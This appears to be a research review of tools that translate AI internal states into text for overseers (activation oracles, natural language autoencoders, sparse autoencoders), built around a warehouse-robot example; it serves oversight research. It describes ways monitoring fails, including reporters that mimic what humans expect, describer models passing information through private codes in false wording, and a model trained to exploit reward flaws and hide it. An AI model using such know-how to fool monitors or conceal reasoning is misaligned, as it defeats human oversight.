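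Much of an oracle's training consists of predicting the text around a state, so it can often work out the nearby words, and even its correct answers may rest on those alone. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, at about 2,300 such points. Roughly 10% of the answers were correct and specific. After the researchers removed the cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text alone, about 5% remained. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, similarly found that on some existing tests a translator does just as well when given the watched model's input but none of its activations.

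In the robot's case, a translator using this shortcut would describe what the camera shows. It would score well on most tests because most labels describe visible things, but it would add little for an overseer that already has the camera feed.

Oracles can detect things that a model's output doesn't yet show. Jakkli and colleagues nudged a model's internal state towards "pirate", weakly enough that its writing hardly changed. A language model that read the writing did not detect the shift, but the oracle did. A robot overseer needs this kind of early warning, but this experiment tested an ordinary word in a language model.

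### Invented patients

Zhao and colleagues measured how often translators invent details. They compared question-answering translators with their own method, AVPO, which first reconstructs the source text from an internal state without seeing any question. A separate language model then answers questions from the reconstruction. The question-answering translators were an activation oracle, LatentQA, and UAV (a decoder that uses an adapter), all trained on the same texts.

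The table shows results for states from Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. A gist question asks what a text is about overall, and a detail question asks for a particular fact. A judge model compared each answer with the source text and scored it from 0 to 4, and the researchers then divided the score by 4. The names come from a separate test on 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, a kind of text that was not in the training data.

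| Translator | Questions answered | Gist score | Detail score | Patient names right | Patient names invented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation oracle | 99.9% | 0.38 | 0.47 | 1% | 99% |
| LatentQA | 100% | 0.42 | 0.53 | 9% | 90% |
| UAV | 100% | 0.45 | 0.53 | 8% | 87% |
| AVPO | 92.9% | 0.59 | 0.62 | 3% | 10% |

The "answered" figure is probably the share of answers without phrases such as "cannot tell", which count as refusals in the scoring, though the paper doesn't define the term separately. The judge gave partial credit, so a gist score of 0.38 doesn't mean that 38% of the answers were right. The question-answering translators almost never declined to answer, but on average they earned about half of the available marks or less. On a larger, 24-billion-parameter model, the oracle and LatentQA answered every question and did slightly better, with gist scores of 0.45 and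 0.48.

The figures for invented names need careful reading because Zhao and colleagues counted any wrong name as invented, including a single initial or a placeholder such as "NAME_1". The activation oracle gave that placeholder in two of the three examples they print, and most overseers would recognise it as a blank. Asking "What is the patient's name?" also encourages a translator to give one. But the other two translators often produced names that look real, such as "Ms. Smith" for a patient called Montgomery.

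The accurate parts of an answer made the invented parts harder to spot. The activation oracle got the patient's sex right 99% of the time and scored 0.52 on the main complaint, but only 0.01 on the additional finding in each summary, such as a medicine or a related symptom. One summary described a 17-year-old with a day of sharp chest pain who had not had a flu vaccine. The oracle's answer described a 35-year-old with a sore throat, a fever of 38.5°C, a recent fall and a prescription for warfarin, a blood thinner. LatentQA's answer included the same age, sore throat, fever and warfarin. UAV's answer had the right age but added warfarin and a mechanical heart valve.

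Three separately trained translators named the same medicine, which appears nowhere in the source. They probably agreed because they had read the same model and were trained on the same texts. An overseer that checked one translation against another would have taken the agreement as confirmation. The example also suggests that keeping the length of the state does not prevent invention, since LatentQA receives the raw state and gave almost the same answer as the oracle.

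AVPO invented far fewer names, mainly because its reconstructions tend to leave the name out. It recovered even fewer correct names than LatentQA or UAV, and its accuracy on the patient's sex was 70%, the same as for a model given no information about the patient. For the robot, this would mean fewer reports of a "secure load" that is about to fall, and more reports that don't mention the load's stability. Omission is the safer error if the overseer knows that it doesn't indicate whether the load is stable, but an overseer that assumes an unmentioned load is stable would be no better off.

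Descriptions from natural language autoencoders also contain false claims, so the problem isn't limited to translators that answer questions.

### What the secret-word tests show

The best evidence that translators can go beyond their labels comes from a version of the game Taboo. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 copies of a language model, each fine-tuned to give hints about one secret word without ever writing it. They fed these models' internal states to an oracle that had never trained on a fine-tuned model and asked it for the word. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. The word was not in the prompt, so the oracle couldn't have copied it from there.

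Later results are higher, although the set-ups differ. Bauer and colleagues report 46.6% on a version of the task. Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles and found accuracies between 17% and 65%. Accuracy also depended on the layer, rising for one 27-billion-parameter model from 6% with states from halfway through the network to 41% with states from three-quarters of the way through. A poor translation may therefore mean that engineers are reading from the wrong layer, and reading from a better one might recover a concept that seemed missing.

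More varied training helps too. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the model one person's name and asked the oracle for details such as that person's favourite food or sport. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with no oracle training to about 14% with the full mixture of training tasks. Accuracy reached 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

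These results show real but limited generalisation. The watched model already had internal patterns for secret words such as "moon" and "leaf" before fine-tuning, and the oracle began as a copy of that model. The oracle therefore had to recognise a familiar concept in an unfamiliar setting. Similarly, a warehouse robot's translator might learn "person nearby" from daytime recordings and still recognise a person at night. That would be very useful, and the secret-word results make it more plausible, but they don't show that a translator could describe a shifting load if nothing had ever linked the internal pattern for it to words. A robot's translator would also start without the shared internal patterns that let the oracle identify the secret words.

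Torrielli and colleagues found that oracles were more accurate when they chose from a list of the 20 possible words, and for some oracles accuracy more than doubled. When an oracle answers in free text, generic words such as "secret" take probability away from the right answer, so its answer can understate what it can distinguish. An overseer could therefore ask about specific hazards instead of requesting an open description. But someone has to write the list, and the method always picks something on it, so if "load will shift" is missing, the answer will be one of the other hazards.

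### More training can make a translator worse

Training the translator on the policy it will watch backfired in one experiment, though it is the natural response to a gap. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) also used secret-word models, built from Qwen3-8B with five different words. They trained some oracles on the original model and others on the word-hiding models, using the same questions and answers for both.

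For models trained only on the game, and not also to refuse questions about the secret, the oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time. An oracle trained on a model with a different secret named it 71% of the time. An oracle trained on a model with the same secret named it only 35% of the time, although it might have been expected to do best. When a model had two secrets, leaf and moon, the oracle trained on leaf had trouble reporting leaf but could still report moon, and the reverse was true of the oracle trained on moon. The differences were smaller for models that had also learned to refuse attempts to extract the secret, and all the oracles did worse on those models.

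A linear detector could still find the secret word inside the failing oracle. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the effects of oracle training from layers 18 to 23, the probability of the right word recovered, which suggests that training had changed how those layers pass information to the output. They add in their summary of the work, *When activation oracles learn not to read*, that the failing oracle is usually confident in its wrong answer.

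They don't fully explain why this happens. The oracle may have learned to treat the secret word as background because the word left a trace in nearly every training state but none of the training questions were about it. If so, a robot translator could develop the same fault. Suppose engineers collect its training data during a month of careless stacking. The shift direction would be active in most of the recordings, but the labels would cover only loads and people, so the translator would learn to disregard the pattern that matters. This is speculative, since the experiment used five artificial secrets and one base model. Still, engineers shouldn't assume that more data from the right robot will help.

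### Labels run out where people stop knowing

Adding labels for the missing concept seems more direct and may work for the shifting crate, but people can write reliable labels only for situations they understand. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, analyses this problem, which applies to any translator that learns from human answers.

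Their example is an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system controls the vault, and part of the system predicts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences end with the diamond stolen and the camera tampered with so that the picture still looks fine. To predict that picture correctly, the system has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state. A "reporter" (a translator, in the terms used here) reads that state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

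People train the reporter on simple cases where they can tell what happened. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. The direct translator works out from the internal state what is actually happening and puts it into words. The human simulator works out what the camera will show and gives the answer that a person watching the footage would give. On every training case where people are right, the following holds:

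direct translator's answer = human simulator's answer = label

The two reporters therefore have the same training error, and nothing in the data favours the honest one. Their answers differ only when the camera misleads people, which is when they need the reporter.

Mistakes in the labels can make training favour the wrong translator. Suppose people watch 1,000 video clips of the warehouse robot and label each load "steady" or "about to shift". In 960 clips, the video shows which it is. In the other 40, the load is about to shift, but the only evidence is a faint vibration in the wheels that the policy has picked up, so the labellers write "steady". A translator that reports the policy's state will disagree with those 40 labels and score 96%, while one that reports what a person would conclude from the video will score 100%, so training will push towards the second. Removing the 40 clips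 would only make the two translators tie, and labelling another 10,000 clips in the same way would not remove the second translator's advantage.

Christiano and colleagues think training could avoid this failure. They find it plausible that the direct translator is the more natural solution, because the system has already worked out what is going on and the reporter only has to translate it. But they want a training method that works even in the worst case, and they could not rule out the human simulator. The evidence from oracles is mixed. The secret-word results look like direct translation, since nobody reading the visible text would have seen the word there, but the oracles that restate nearby text behave more like the human simulator.

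Their vault is also an easier case than an unnamed concept in one respect, because "The camera has been tampered with" is a plain English sentence and the only problem is getting an honest answer. If the policy's concept is a pattern of vibration that no engineer has noticed, nobody knows what to ask. But the overseer may not need the concept itself, because "Will anything fall if the robot brakes now?" is an ordinary question even if the pattern used to answer it has no name.

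That suggests taking labels from what happened next rather than from what people could see at the time. Bauer and colleagues do something similar with language models, having another model cut a piece of reasoning in two and write a question about the second half. The question is chosen so that its answer can't be found in the text of the first half but might be found in the internal state. Switching to these questions was the most effective single change they made, raising the oracle's overall score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, though the improved oracle still made things up frequently.

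A robot's recordings also cover what happened after it acted. If the sensors show that the load slid after the robot braked, the 40 misleading clips get the right label and the direct translator does better. This is probably the best available remedy for the shifting crate, but somebody still has to think of asking whether the load slid. The recordings show the effect of braking only in cases where the robot braked, and serious accidents may be too rare to learn from. In the vault, where the plan itself interferes with the sensors, even the recorded outcome would be wrong.

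The Alignment Research Center also offered prizes for ways to make the honest reporter win, and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* sorts most of them into families and describes how each could fail. For example, one family rewards reporters whose answers change when the internal state changes, because a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the camera picture is the same. A dishonest reporter could earn this reward by using the state as a source of random numbers. In the warehouse, it would write "the load may shift" about as often as it should, but at random rather than when the load was about to shift.

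Another family rewards answers that are useful to a second model. In the most common version, the second model predicts the first system's activations from the reporter's answers, which should force the answers to contain real information about the state. The center objected that the information need not be in the meaning of the words. A reporter could vary its phrasing, or give arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check, and the second model could learn to decode the pattern.

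## Does rebuilding the internal state from the text show what was left out?

Rebuilding the internal state from the text can show that the translation is incomplete. But a small gap may contain the fact that matters most, and a largely false description can produce a good reconstruction. The method is still worth examining because it measures what the text omits without anyone first having to name the missing concept.

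The natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles the prize entries in which a second model predicts the activations from the reporter's answers, so the same objection applies, that the words may lose their ordinary meaning. Researchers can now use NLAs to check how far that happens, at least in language models.

### How an NLA learns to describe a state

In the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built, the describing model receives the state h where a word would normally go, along with a fixed instruction, and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The rebuilding model is a copy that stops at the layer h came from. It reads z, and a final linear step converts its last activation into ĥ, a guess at h.

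In the warm start, the initial training on written summaries, the researchers cut passages of text at random points, recorded the state at the last token, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize what a language model would be thinking about there. They gave Claude only the text, so its summaries were informed guesses. One model learned to produce the summary from the state, and the other learned to do the reverse.

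In the main stage, the describing model writes descriptions and the rebuilding model estimates the state from each one. Reinforcement learning makes descriptions that lead to smaller errors more likely, while the rebuilding model learns by ordinary regression. Both are trained to reduce the average squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖², and a penalty keeps the descriptions close in style to those of the warm start. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled even as the rebuilding improved.

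The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average state. A model that always predicted the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8, so even the best leave about a fifth of the variation unexplained.

An overseer might hope to detect omissions from the residual, r = h − ĥ, which is the original internal state minus the rebuilt one. If the description of the warehouse robot's state never mentions that the load will shift, the rebuilding model has no basis for including the shift direction in ĥ. That direction should then appear in r, and the overseer could use the size of r as a sign that the text is incomplete.

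### A small gap can decide the action

Suppose the robot's state is h = (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), where the numbers are again the strengths of the load, person and shift directions. The description is "carrying a load, nobody near", and the rebuilding model recovers the first two numbers exactly, giving ĥ = (0.9, 0.1, 0). The squared length of h is 0.81 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.83. The residual accounts for 0.01 of that, or 1.2%, which is small enough that almost any overseer would accept the translation.

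Now suppose the controller slows gently instead of braking hard whenever this score is above 1.5:

score = 1 × (load) + 10 × (shift)

The load contributes 0.9 and the shift contributes 1.0, for a total of 1.9, so the robot slows gently. The unread 1.2% of the state supplies more than half of the score. This can happen in an ordinary network because later layers can multiply a weak signal by a large weight. The rebuilding error counts a unit in every direction equally, regardless of how the policy uses it.

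FVE also hides the omission of rare concepts, because it averages over many states. Imagine that the robot carries a load half of the time and has a person nearby a fifth of the time, each with a strength of 0.9 when present and 0 otherwise. One state in twenty has a load that will shift, with a signal of 0.8, much stronger than before. If these occur independently, the variances are 0.2025 for the load, 0.1296 for the person and 0.0304 for the shift. An NLA that rebuilt the first two perfectly but never mentioned the shift would miss every dangerous load and still have an FVE of 0.92, higher than any of the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated.

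Real networks can show a similar mismatch between size and effect. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe an experiment that split a language model's representation of a concept into two components. One component, a sparse combination of directions that make particular words more likely, held about 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for the matching component of a second concept brought the second concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder, which held over 90% of the variance, did so in 5%. The experiment covered one task on models that outsiders can't inspect, and Shi and colleagues found no replication.

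Conversely, a large residual can have no practical importance. The same survey describes a language model in which the direction with the most variance at one site had no effect on the output after the first position in the text. A translator that ignored this direction would leave a large residual.

Training for better rebuilding may even remove useful information from the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 steps and tested them throughout. Results on every test improved during the first 100 steps. After that, rebuilding kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at mentioning a plausible method behind a maths answer that the model gave without writing out any steps, and at revealing the period in which a book was written.

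Bazzani and Mossing suggest that this information did little to reduce the rebuilding error, so content that reduced it more took its place. Other scores levelled off after those 100 steps, such as the one for telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. For these, they suggest that the state may not contain the information at all. The distinction matters for the robot, because no translator can report a danger that the controller hasn't represented at the layer and moment the translator reads.

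This competition for space would probably be stronger for an overseer in a warehouse, which needs a new translation several times a second and so has no time for 500 tokens. Under this objective, a shorter description would favour whatever explains the most variance.

### False descriptions can rebuild the state well

The rebuilding model needs words to correspond consistently to states, but the words don't have to be true. Suppose the describing model writes "the floor is wet" whenever the load is about to shift. The rebuilding model can learn to add the shift direction whenever it reads those words. The residual disappears, but the overseer reads about a wet floor and doesn't learn that the load is about to shift.

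*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) summarises an experiment that directly tested whether good reconstruction requires true descriptions. The researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B in the same way, except that one had a warm start on deliberately false descriptions. After the main training, the normal NLA had an FVE of 0.70 and the one with the false start had 0.68. Yet a language model judged only 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims plausible, and 0.7% of the other's. The normal NLA's figure had been 21% after its warm start, so training for reconstruction had made its claims less plausible.

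The false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which may have given the rebuilding model much of what it needed. The experiment also used one fairly small model and a reduced training set, and larger NLAs appear to be considerably more accurate. But it shows that an NLA can have a respectable FVE when almost everything it writes is wrong, so engineers can't use the score to verify that its descriptions are true.

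Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested which words the rebuilding model relies on. The test replaces one specific claim in a publicly released NLA's description with a false one and checks whether the rebuilding gets worse. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the original descriptions scored 0.84. Changing a claim made a noticeable difference for only about 2% of the 1,517 specific claims. Rewording the descriptions did little harm, but hiding their content words ruined the rebuilding, so the score seems to depend on the general subject.

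The 2% is a lower bound, because the test is not very sensitive. In a control using a topic known to be in the state, the test succeeded only 28% of the time. Dingeto thinks most of the specific facts were never in the state. If so, the describing model was adding detail to a correct theme, and the rebuilding error penalized this only slightly.

More troublingly, the two models could develop a private code, using false wording to pass real information. Dingeto found such codes in all five standard training runs on small artificial worlds, where a program had access to every fact. Switching to a rebuilding model that had never trained with the describing model exposed the codes. Reliance on the coded wording fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while reliance on true claims persisted.

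NLAs on real language models show little sign of such codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and each change reduced FVE only slightly. Denamganaï had an outside model reword descriptions from a released NLA. The typical rewording moved the rebuilt state only 2.1% as far as substituting a description of a different state did, although about one in twenty moved it more than 25% as far.

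So private codes are probably not the main problem today. But all these NLAs were first trained on plentiful English summaries and then penalized for drifting from them. A robot's translator would have far fewer summaries to learn from, and nobody has tested whether its words would keep their ordinary meanings under the same training.

Training the policy itself to make its states easier to rebuild can shrink the residual by removing content from those states. Dingeto tried this with language models, moving each state towards its own reconstruction, and the model lost content that a detector had previously been able to read. Dingeto had more success training the model to keep chosen content readable. New NLAs then described that content truthfully in the artificial worlds, but on a real language model with 160 million parameters, only 44 to 46% of their statements about it were true. This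 method could help with shifting loads, but only once engineers know about them, because somebody has to choose the content.

### Picking out a state without describing it correctly

Denamganaï distinguishes identification, the ability to tell which state a description belongs to, from discrimination, the ability to tell a true description of a state from a false one. NLA training rewards identification, because the description must lead back to one particular state, but it does not require the description to rule out a false account of that state.

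To compare the two abilities, Denamganaï used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and states from 40 conversations. The rebuilding model acted as the judge: it rebuilt a state from each candidate description c, and the description whose rebuilt state made the smallest angle with the real state h was chosen. This judge has a large advantage over any overseer because it was trained with the describing model and its rebuilt states are compared with the real one.

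The correct description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It beat altered versions of itself with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points over 35 conversations. The 95% interval, 47% to 73%, includes the 50% expected by chance. Versions with two or four false claims were about as hard to reject.

The angles explain why. The rebuilt state already misses the real one by about 22 degrees, and this is how much further off it is after each kind of change:

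| Change to the description | Average increase in error |
| --- | --- |
| One word swapped mechanically | 0.05° |
| One claim made false | 0.06° |
| Light rewording that keeps every claim | 1.78° |
| Replaced by a description of another state | 23.86° |

Changing one word to make the description false moves the rebuilt state by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error of 22 degrees. The new error is therefore roughly √(22² + 1.6²) = 22.06 degrees, an increase of only 0.06. Rewording the description while keeping it true is about thirty times more disruptive than this false word.

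For the robot, "the load is steady" and "the load is unsteady" would be such a rival pair. Either could appear in an otherwise correct description of a tall crate, an aisle and a pallet ahead, and the residual would be nearly the same size in both cases.

Denamganaï assumed that the NLA's own description was true, but NLAs often make false claims, so some of the comparisons may have been between two false claims. If only half of the altered claims were originally true, the judge could have been right about 70% of the time on the true ones and still averaged 60%. The study also tested only one NLA, and only claims that a reader could check against the conversation, not claims about what the model was planning.

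The angle may also make poor use of the information in the rebuilding model's output. A small detector trained on that output scored 0.90 at separating original descriptions from superficially corrupted ones, while the angle scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Denamganaï had not yet tried the detector on the one-claim rivals. If it worked on them, a better judge might be enough, without changing the NLA. If it didn't, training would have to include false rivals that the description must beat.

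Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the philosophical version of this argument. They divide a description into an identifying part, which picks out the state, and a characterizing part, which says what the state does. In their example, a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and an NLA describes it as the model deciding to soften bad news. The vocabulary may be enough to identify the state. The claim about softening bad news can then affect the reconstruction score only through its wording, whether or not it is true.

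In one experiment, a language model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers found an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas and replaced it with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This test could have refuted the explanation that the model used the Texas feature to find its answer, because the answer might not have changed. By contrast, a test that rebuilds the activation from text can't distinguish "the state where Dallas is" from "the Lone Star State" if both lead back to the same activation, even though only the first phrase shows why Texas was relevant to the question.

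Šekrst and Geld accept that characterizing words can affect the rebuilt state, so their cleanest examples are idealised. Even so, a good FVE supports "slowing down because someone is nearby", which explains what the robot's state is doing, much less than "a tall crate in aisle four", which helps to identify the state. Explanations like the first are the most important sentences an overseer reads.

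They propose testing such explanations by intervention. Engineers would edit the doubtful clause, rebuild the state from both versions of the text, add the difference to the model's real state and see whether its behaviour changes as the clause implies. This seems more practical for a robot than for many other systems, because the controller can run in a simulator. But the method needs a clause to edit, so it can't test a concept that the text never mentions.

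### What NLAs have found in spite of this

Anthropic's audits show that imperfect descriptions can still lead to discoveries. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and suggested that the model suspected the user was a native Russian speaker. These descriptions led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to examine the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

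In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on it. A separate method, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, supported this account.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave auditing agents a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide that it was doing so. Agents with an NLA could find the root cause of this behaviour without seeing the model's training data, but agents with a sparse autoencoder, an older tool for breaking states into parts, did not do so reliably. The NLA's training text contained nothing about the hidden behaviour, though the NLA started as a copy of the model that had it.

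Bazzani and Mossing provide some more systematic evidence. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a writer's native language, a blogger's age group and the period of a book, either from the text or from NLA descriptions of its own internal states while reading the text. The model did better with the descriptions for almost every wording of the question, so the descriptions contained knowledge that the model had but could not readily report.

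Researchers at Anthropic read NLA output for its themes. Claims about the general subject are more often true than claims about names or details, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring positions is more reliable than one that appears once. On average, deleting true claims from a description harms the rebuilding more than deleting false ones, but the effect is too erratic for checking individual claims. All of these patterns come from claims about the text, since nobody could mark claims about the model's thinking as true or false.

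Bazzani and Mossing also made the descriptions substantially more accurate by adding 50 training steps that rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. The main drawback was that the NLA became less likely to mention a concept that researchers had inserted into the state. That is worrying here because the surrounding text gives no reason to expect an inserted concept. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

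These successes make NLAs valuable for producing hypotheses that people then investigate. The warehouse overseer has only a fraction of a second before the crate falls, which is too little time to go through the training data. Every concept in the audits also had an ordinary name, such as Russian or a stored answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as a hidden trigger that other methods can detect. They don't know how much this limits NLAs.

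### What turns up in the residual

Sparse autoencoders offer the best evidence about what residuals contain. They rebuild a state without using words, by adding up a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + residual

Each d is a direction and each z is its strength, and most strengths are zero. People or language models name the directions afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate them. Nobody chooses the directions in advance, so the residual is appealing for the same reason as in an NLA.

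*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024), an early study of these residuals, found that they were far from random. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, a linear formula applied to the original state explained 15% to 72% of the variation in the residual and 70% to 95% of the variation in its size, depending on the autoencoder. Larger autoencoders mostly did poorly on the same passages as smaller ones.

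Engels and colleagues suggest that the predictable part of the error contains features the dictionary had not yet learned. The unpredictable part seems to be different, because new autoencoders trained on it did worse and found features that were harder to interpret. When the researchers ran the language model on rebuilt states, both parts of the error worsened its predictions in proportion to their size.

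Later work confirmed that some missing features can be recovered. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained sparse autoencoders on about 195,000 medical questions and answers instead of general text. These autoencoders explained up to 20% more of the variance than general-purpose ones and learned specific features, such as one for infectious mononucleosis. They also left a smaller residual, which was harder to predict linearly.

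This is encouraging for robots because a warehouse is also a narrow setting. A dictionary trained only on warehouse recordings might have enough features to include one for a shifting load. But O'Neill and colleagues could learn what a feature meant by reading the medical text that activated it, while the robot's engineers would have to watch recordings and guess what the crates had in common.

The residual also contains the autoencoder's own errors. Shi and colleagues list several sources besides missing features. Some training penalties make the autoencoder underestimate the strength of directions it has found correctly. Some dictionary entries never activate. A state may have dense or curved structure that a few straight directions can't capture. How much comes from each source can't be determined from the size of the residual.

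A smaller residual also doesn't mean that the dictionary has found the right concepts. In one artificial test that Shi and colleagues review, researchers built states from 3,200 known directions. Two types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only three of the directions. When some directions were, more realistically, much more common than others, the autoencoders explained 71% of the variance and matched 7 to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. Other designs recovered more, but this method is most likely to miss rare directions, such as one that represents a rare hazard.

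Even a residual of zero is compatible with very different readings, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves for a simple case. Suppose the state is only a load direction v with strength a, and u is some unrelated direction at right angles to it. A dictionary could contain these two entries:

d₊ = 0.1v + 0.995u and d₋ = 0.1v − 0.995u

Adding 5a of each gives a · v, because the u parts cancel. The residual is zero, but each entry points almost entirely along u, so someone naming the entries one at a time could easily name them after u instead of v. Another dictionary could do the same with a different direction unrelated to v. The proof shows that such dictionaries exist, but not that training usually finds them.

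The closest evidence on policies that don't work in language comes from small networks trained on records of chess and Othello games. Shi and colleagues report that in chess, the best sparse autoencoders scored 0.85 at recovering the board, while linear detectors trained on the same states scored 0.98. The networks had therefore represented facts about the board that the autoencoders failed to isolate. But training the detectors required knowing which facts to look for, and overseers don't know that when a concept is unnamed.

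### When a residual is a usable warning

A residual is most useful when it changes what the policy would do. Engineers could test for this by running the rest of the controller twice, once on the real state h and once on the rebuilt state ĥ, and comparing the actions. In the example with the 1.2% residual, the robot slows gently on the real state, which gives a score of 1.9, but brakes hard on the rebuilt state, which gives 0.9. The text evidently lacks the reason for slowing gently, and the overseer can learn this just before ordering a stop.

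Researchers already do something similar when they put rebuilt states back into a language model and measure how much its predictions worsen. With current NLAs, the test would probably give many false warnings, because a rebuilt state that is missing 20 to 40% of the variation could change the model's action for many mundane reasons. The result also depends on the layer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced a state with one rebuilt from an edited description, Claude Haiku 3.5 changed its planned rhyme, but Claude Opus 4.6 did not.

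The size of the residual can help too, if engineers compare it with what is normal for similar states. Otherwise, the overseer may mostly learn that the robot is in a situation the translator always rebuilds badly, such as turning a corner. Engineers would still have to decide how far above normal the residual must be to trigger an alarm. Fitting errors can also be large, so a residual that keeps pointing in the same direction deserves more attention than one that varies at random. Engineers could look through the recordings for what the moments with that consistent residual have in common.

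A small residual gives much less information than a large one. It could mean that the description is complete, that the missing part is small but decisive, or that a false description happened to produce the right state. The rebuilding model may also have filled the gap itself. If badly stacked crates usually come from aisle seven, it can learn to add the shift direction whenever it reads "aisle seven", even though the text never mentions the danger. In Case B, where the danger is a combination of the two familiar directions, there is no residual. An overseer that trusted the text because the residual was small would be wrong in every situation here except the first.

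## Can the translator or the overseer say that it cannot read a state?

Existing translators can give a useful measure of uncertainty when they have words for the right answer. No published translator appears to have been trained to mark an unnamed concept as unreadable, and the most accurate way of getting an answer with a confidence score would hide such a concept. An overseer can also look for gaps by checking whether the policy's behavior matches what the translation suggests, but this may not give a warning before the first accident.

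### Three reports of doubt

Suppose the warehouse robot is carrying the badly stacked crate towards a person. A translator could qualify its text in three ways. People easily confuse them, so they need short names.

An *unsure* report would be "either a person or a pallet is ahead, probably a person". The translator has words for both but cannot determine which applies. A *no-match* report would be "this state matches nothing in my vocabulary". A *gap* report would be "carrying a load, person nearby, and another active part of the state that I cannot describe".

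An unsure report doesn't help with the shifting load, because it mentions only concepts the translator already has words for. A no-match report would help if the unnamed concept dominated the state, but a working robot is nearly always carrying something, turning or approaching someone, so its state will usually contain familiar content too. The overseer therefore mostly needs gap reports. These are also the hardest to produce, because the translator has to describe one part of the state correctly and detect that its description leaves out another part.

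Language models that answer ordinary questions also decline for different reasons. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared ambiguous questions (such as when the film *Casino Royale* came out), questions beyond a model's knowledge (such as who wrote a novel that doesn't exist), and harmful requests. For each reason, they took 64 pairs of questions that differed only in the problematic part, and subtracted the model's average internal state on the answerable questions from its average on the others.

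Adding the resulting direction to the middle layers of Qwen3-4B could make the model decline more often, including on questions it should have answered. The direction for one reason also affected how often the model declined for the other reasons, so the directions seem to overlap. If the same is true of translators, training one to report uncertainty could produce more of all three reports. The overseer would then see more warnings without knowing whether the translator was choosing between two familiar concepts or had missed one.

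### How well an oracle's confidence matches its accuracy

The most thorough study of doubt in translators concerns unsure reports. Torrielli and colleagues tested four activation oracles, which read language models with 8 to 27 billion parameters from the Qwen and Gemma families. The task was the secret-word game, with 20 possible words. Each word came with 100 prompts and three wordings of the question, which gave 6,000 answers for each method on each oracle. They compared five ways of attaching a confidence to an answer:

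- **Answer probability:** the probability that the oracle gave to the word it wrote.
- **Agreement:** ask the same question 20 times with some randomness, take the most common answer, and use its share of the 20 as the confidence.
- **Written number:** ask the oracle how confident it is on a scale of 0 to 100.
- **Fixed labels:** calculate how likely the oracle is to reply with each of five labels, from "very low" to "very high", and use the probability of "very high".
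- **Forced choice:** calculate the probability of each of the 20 words, and divide by their total so that the results add up to 100%.

Calibration error measures how far stated confidence is from actual accuracy. The researchers sorted answers into ten bands by confidence and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right. If answers given with 80% confidence are right 60% of the time, that band is off by 0.20. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band. An oracle can get a low error by always giving a confidence close to its overall accuracy, but that wouldn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. The last column of the table therefore shows how often a right answer got a higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

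| Method | Error, Qwen3-8B | Error, Qwen3.6-27B | Error, Gemma-2-9B | Error, Gemma-3-27B | Right ranked above wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer probability | 0.255 | 0.131 | 0.037 | 0.151 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement, default randomness | 0.057 | 0.147 | 0.177 | 0.134 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Written number | 0.582 | 0.753 | 0.783 | 0.562 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Fixed labels | 0.425 | 0.069 | 0.181 | 0.088 | 0.64–0.81 |
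| Forced choice | 0.078 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.131 | 0.92–0.96 |

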